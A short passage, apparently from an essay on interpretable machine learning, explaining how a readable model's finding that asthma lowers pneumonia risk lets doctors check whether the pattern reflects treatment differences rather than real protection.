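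A readable model can at least help doctors decide what to test next. A doctor who sees that a model assigns a lower risk to pneumonia patients with asthma can look for such patients who reached hospital late or went without intensive care. If asthma itself protected people, those patients should have done well too.
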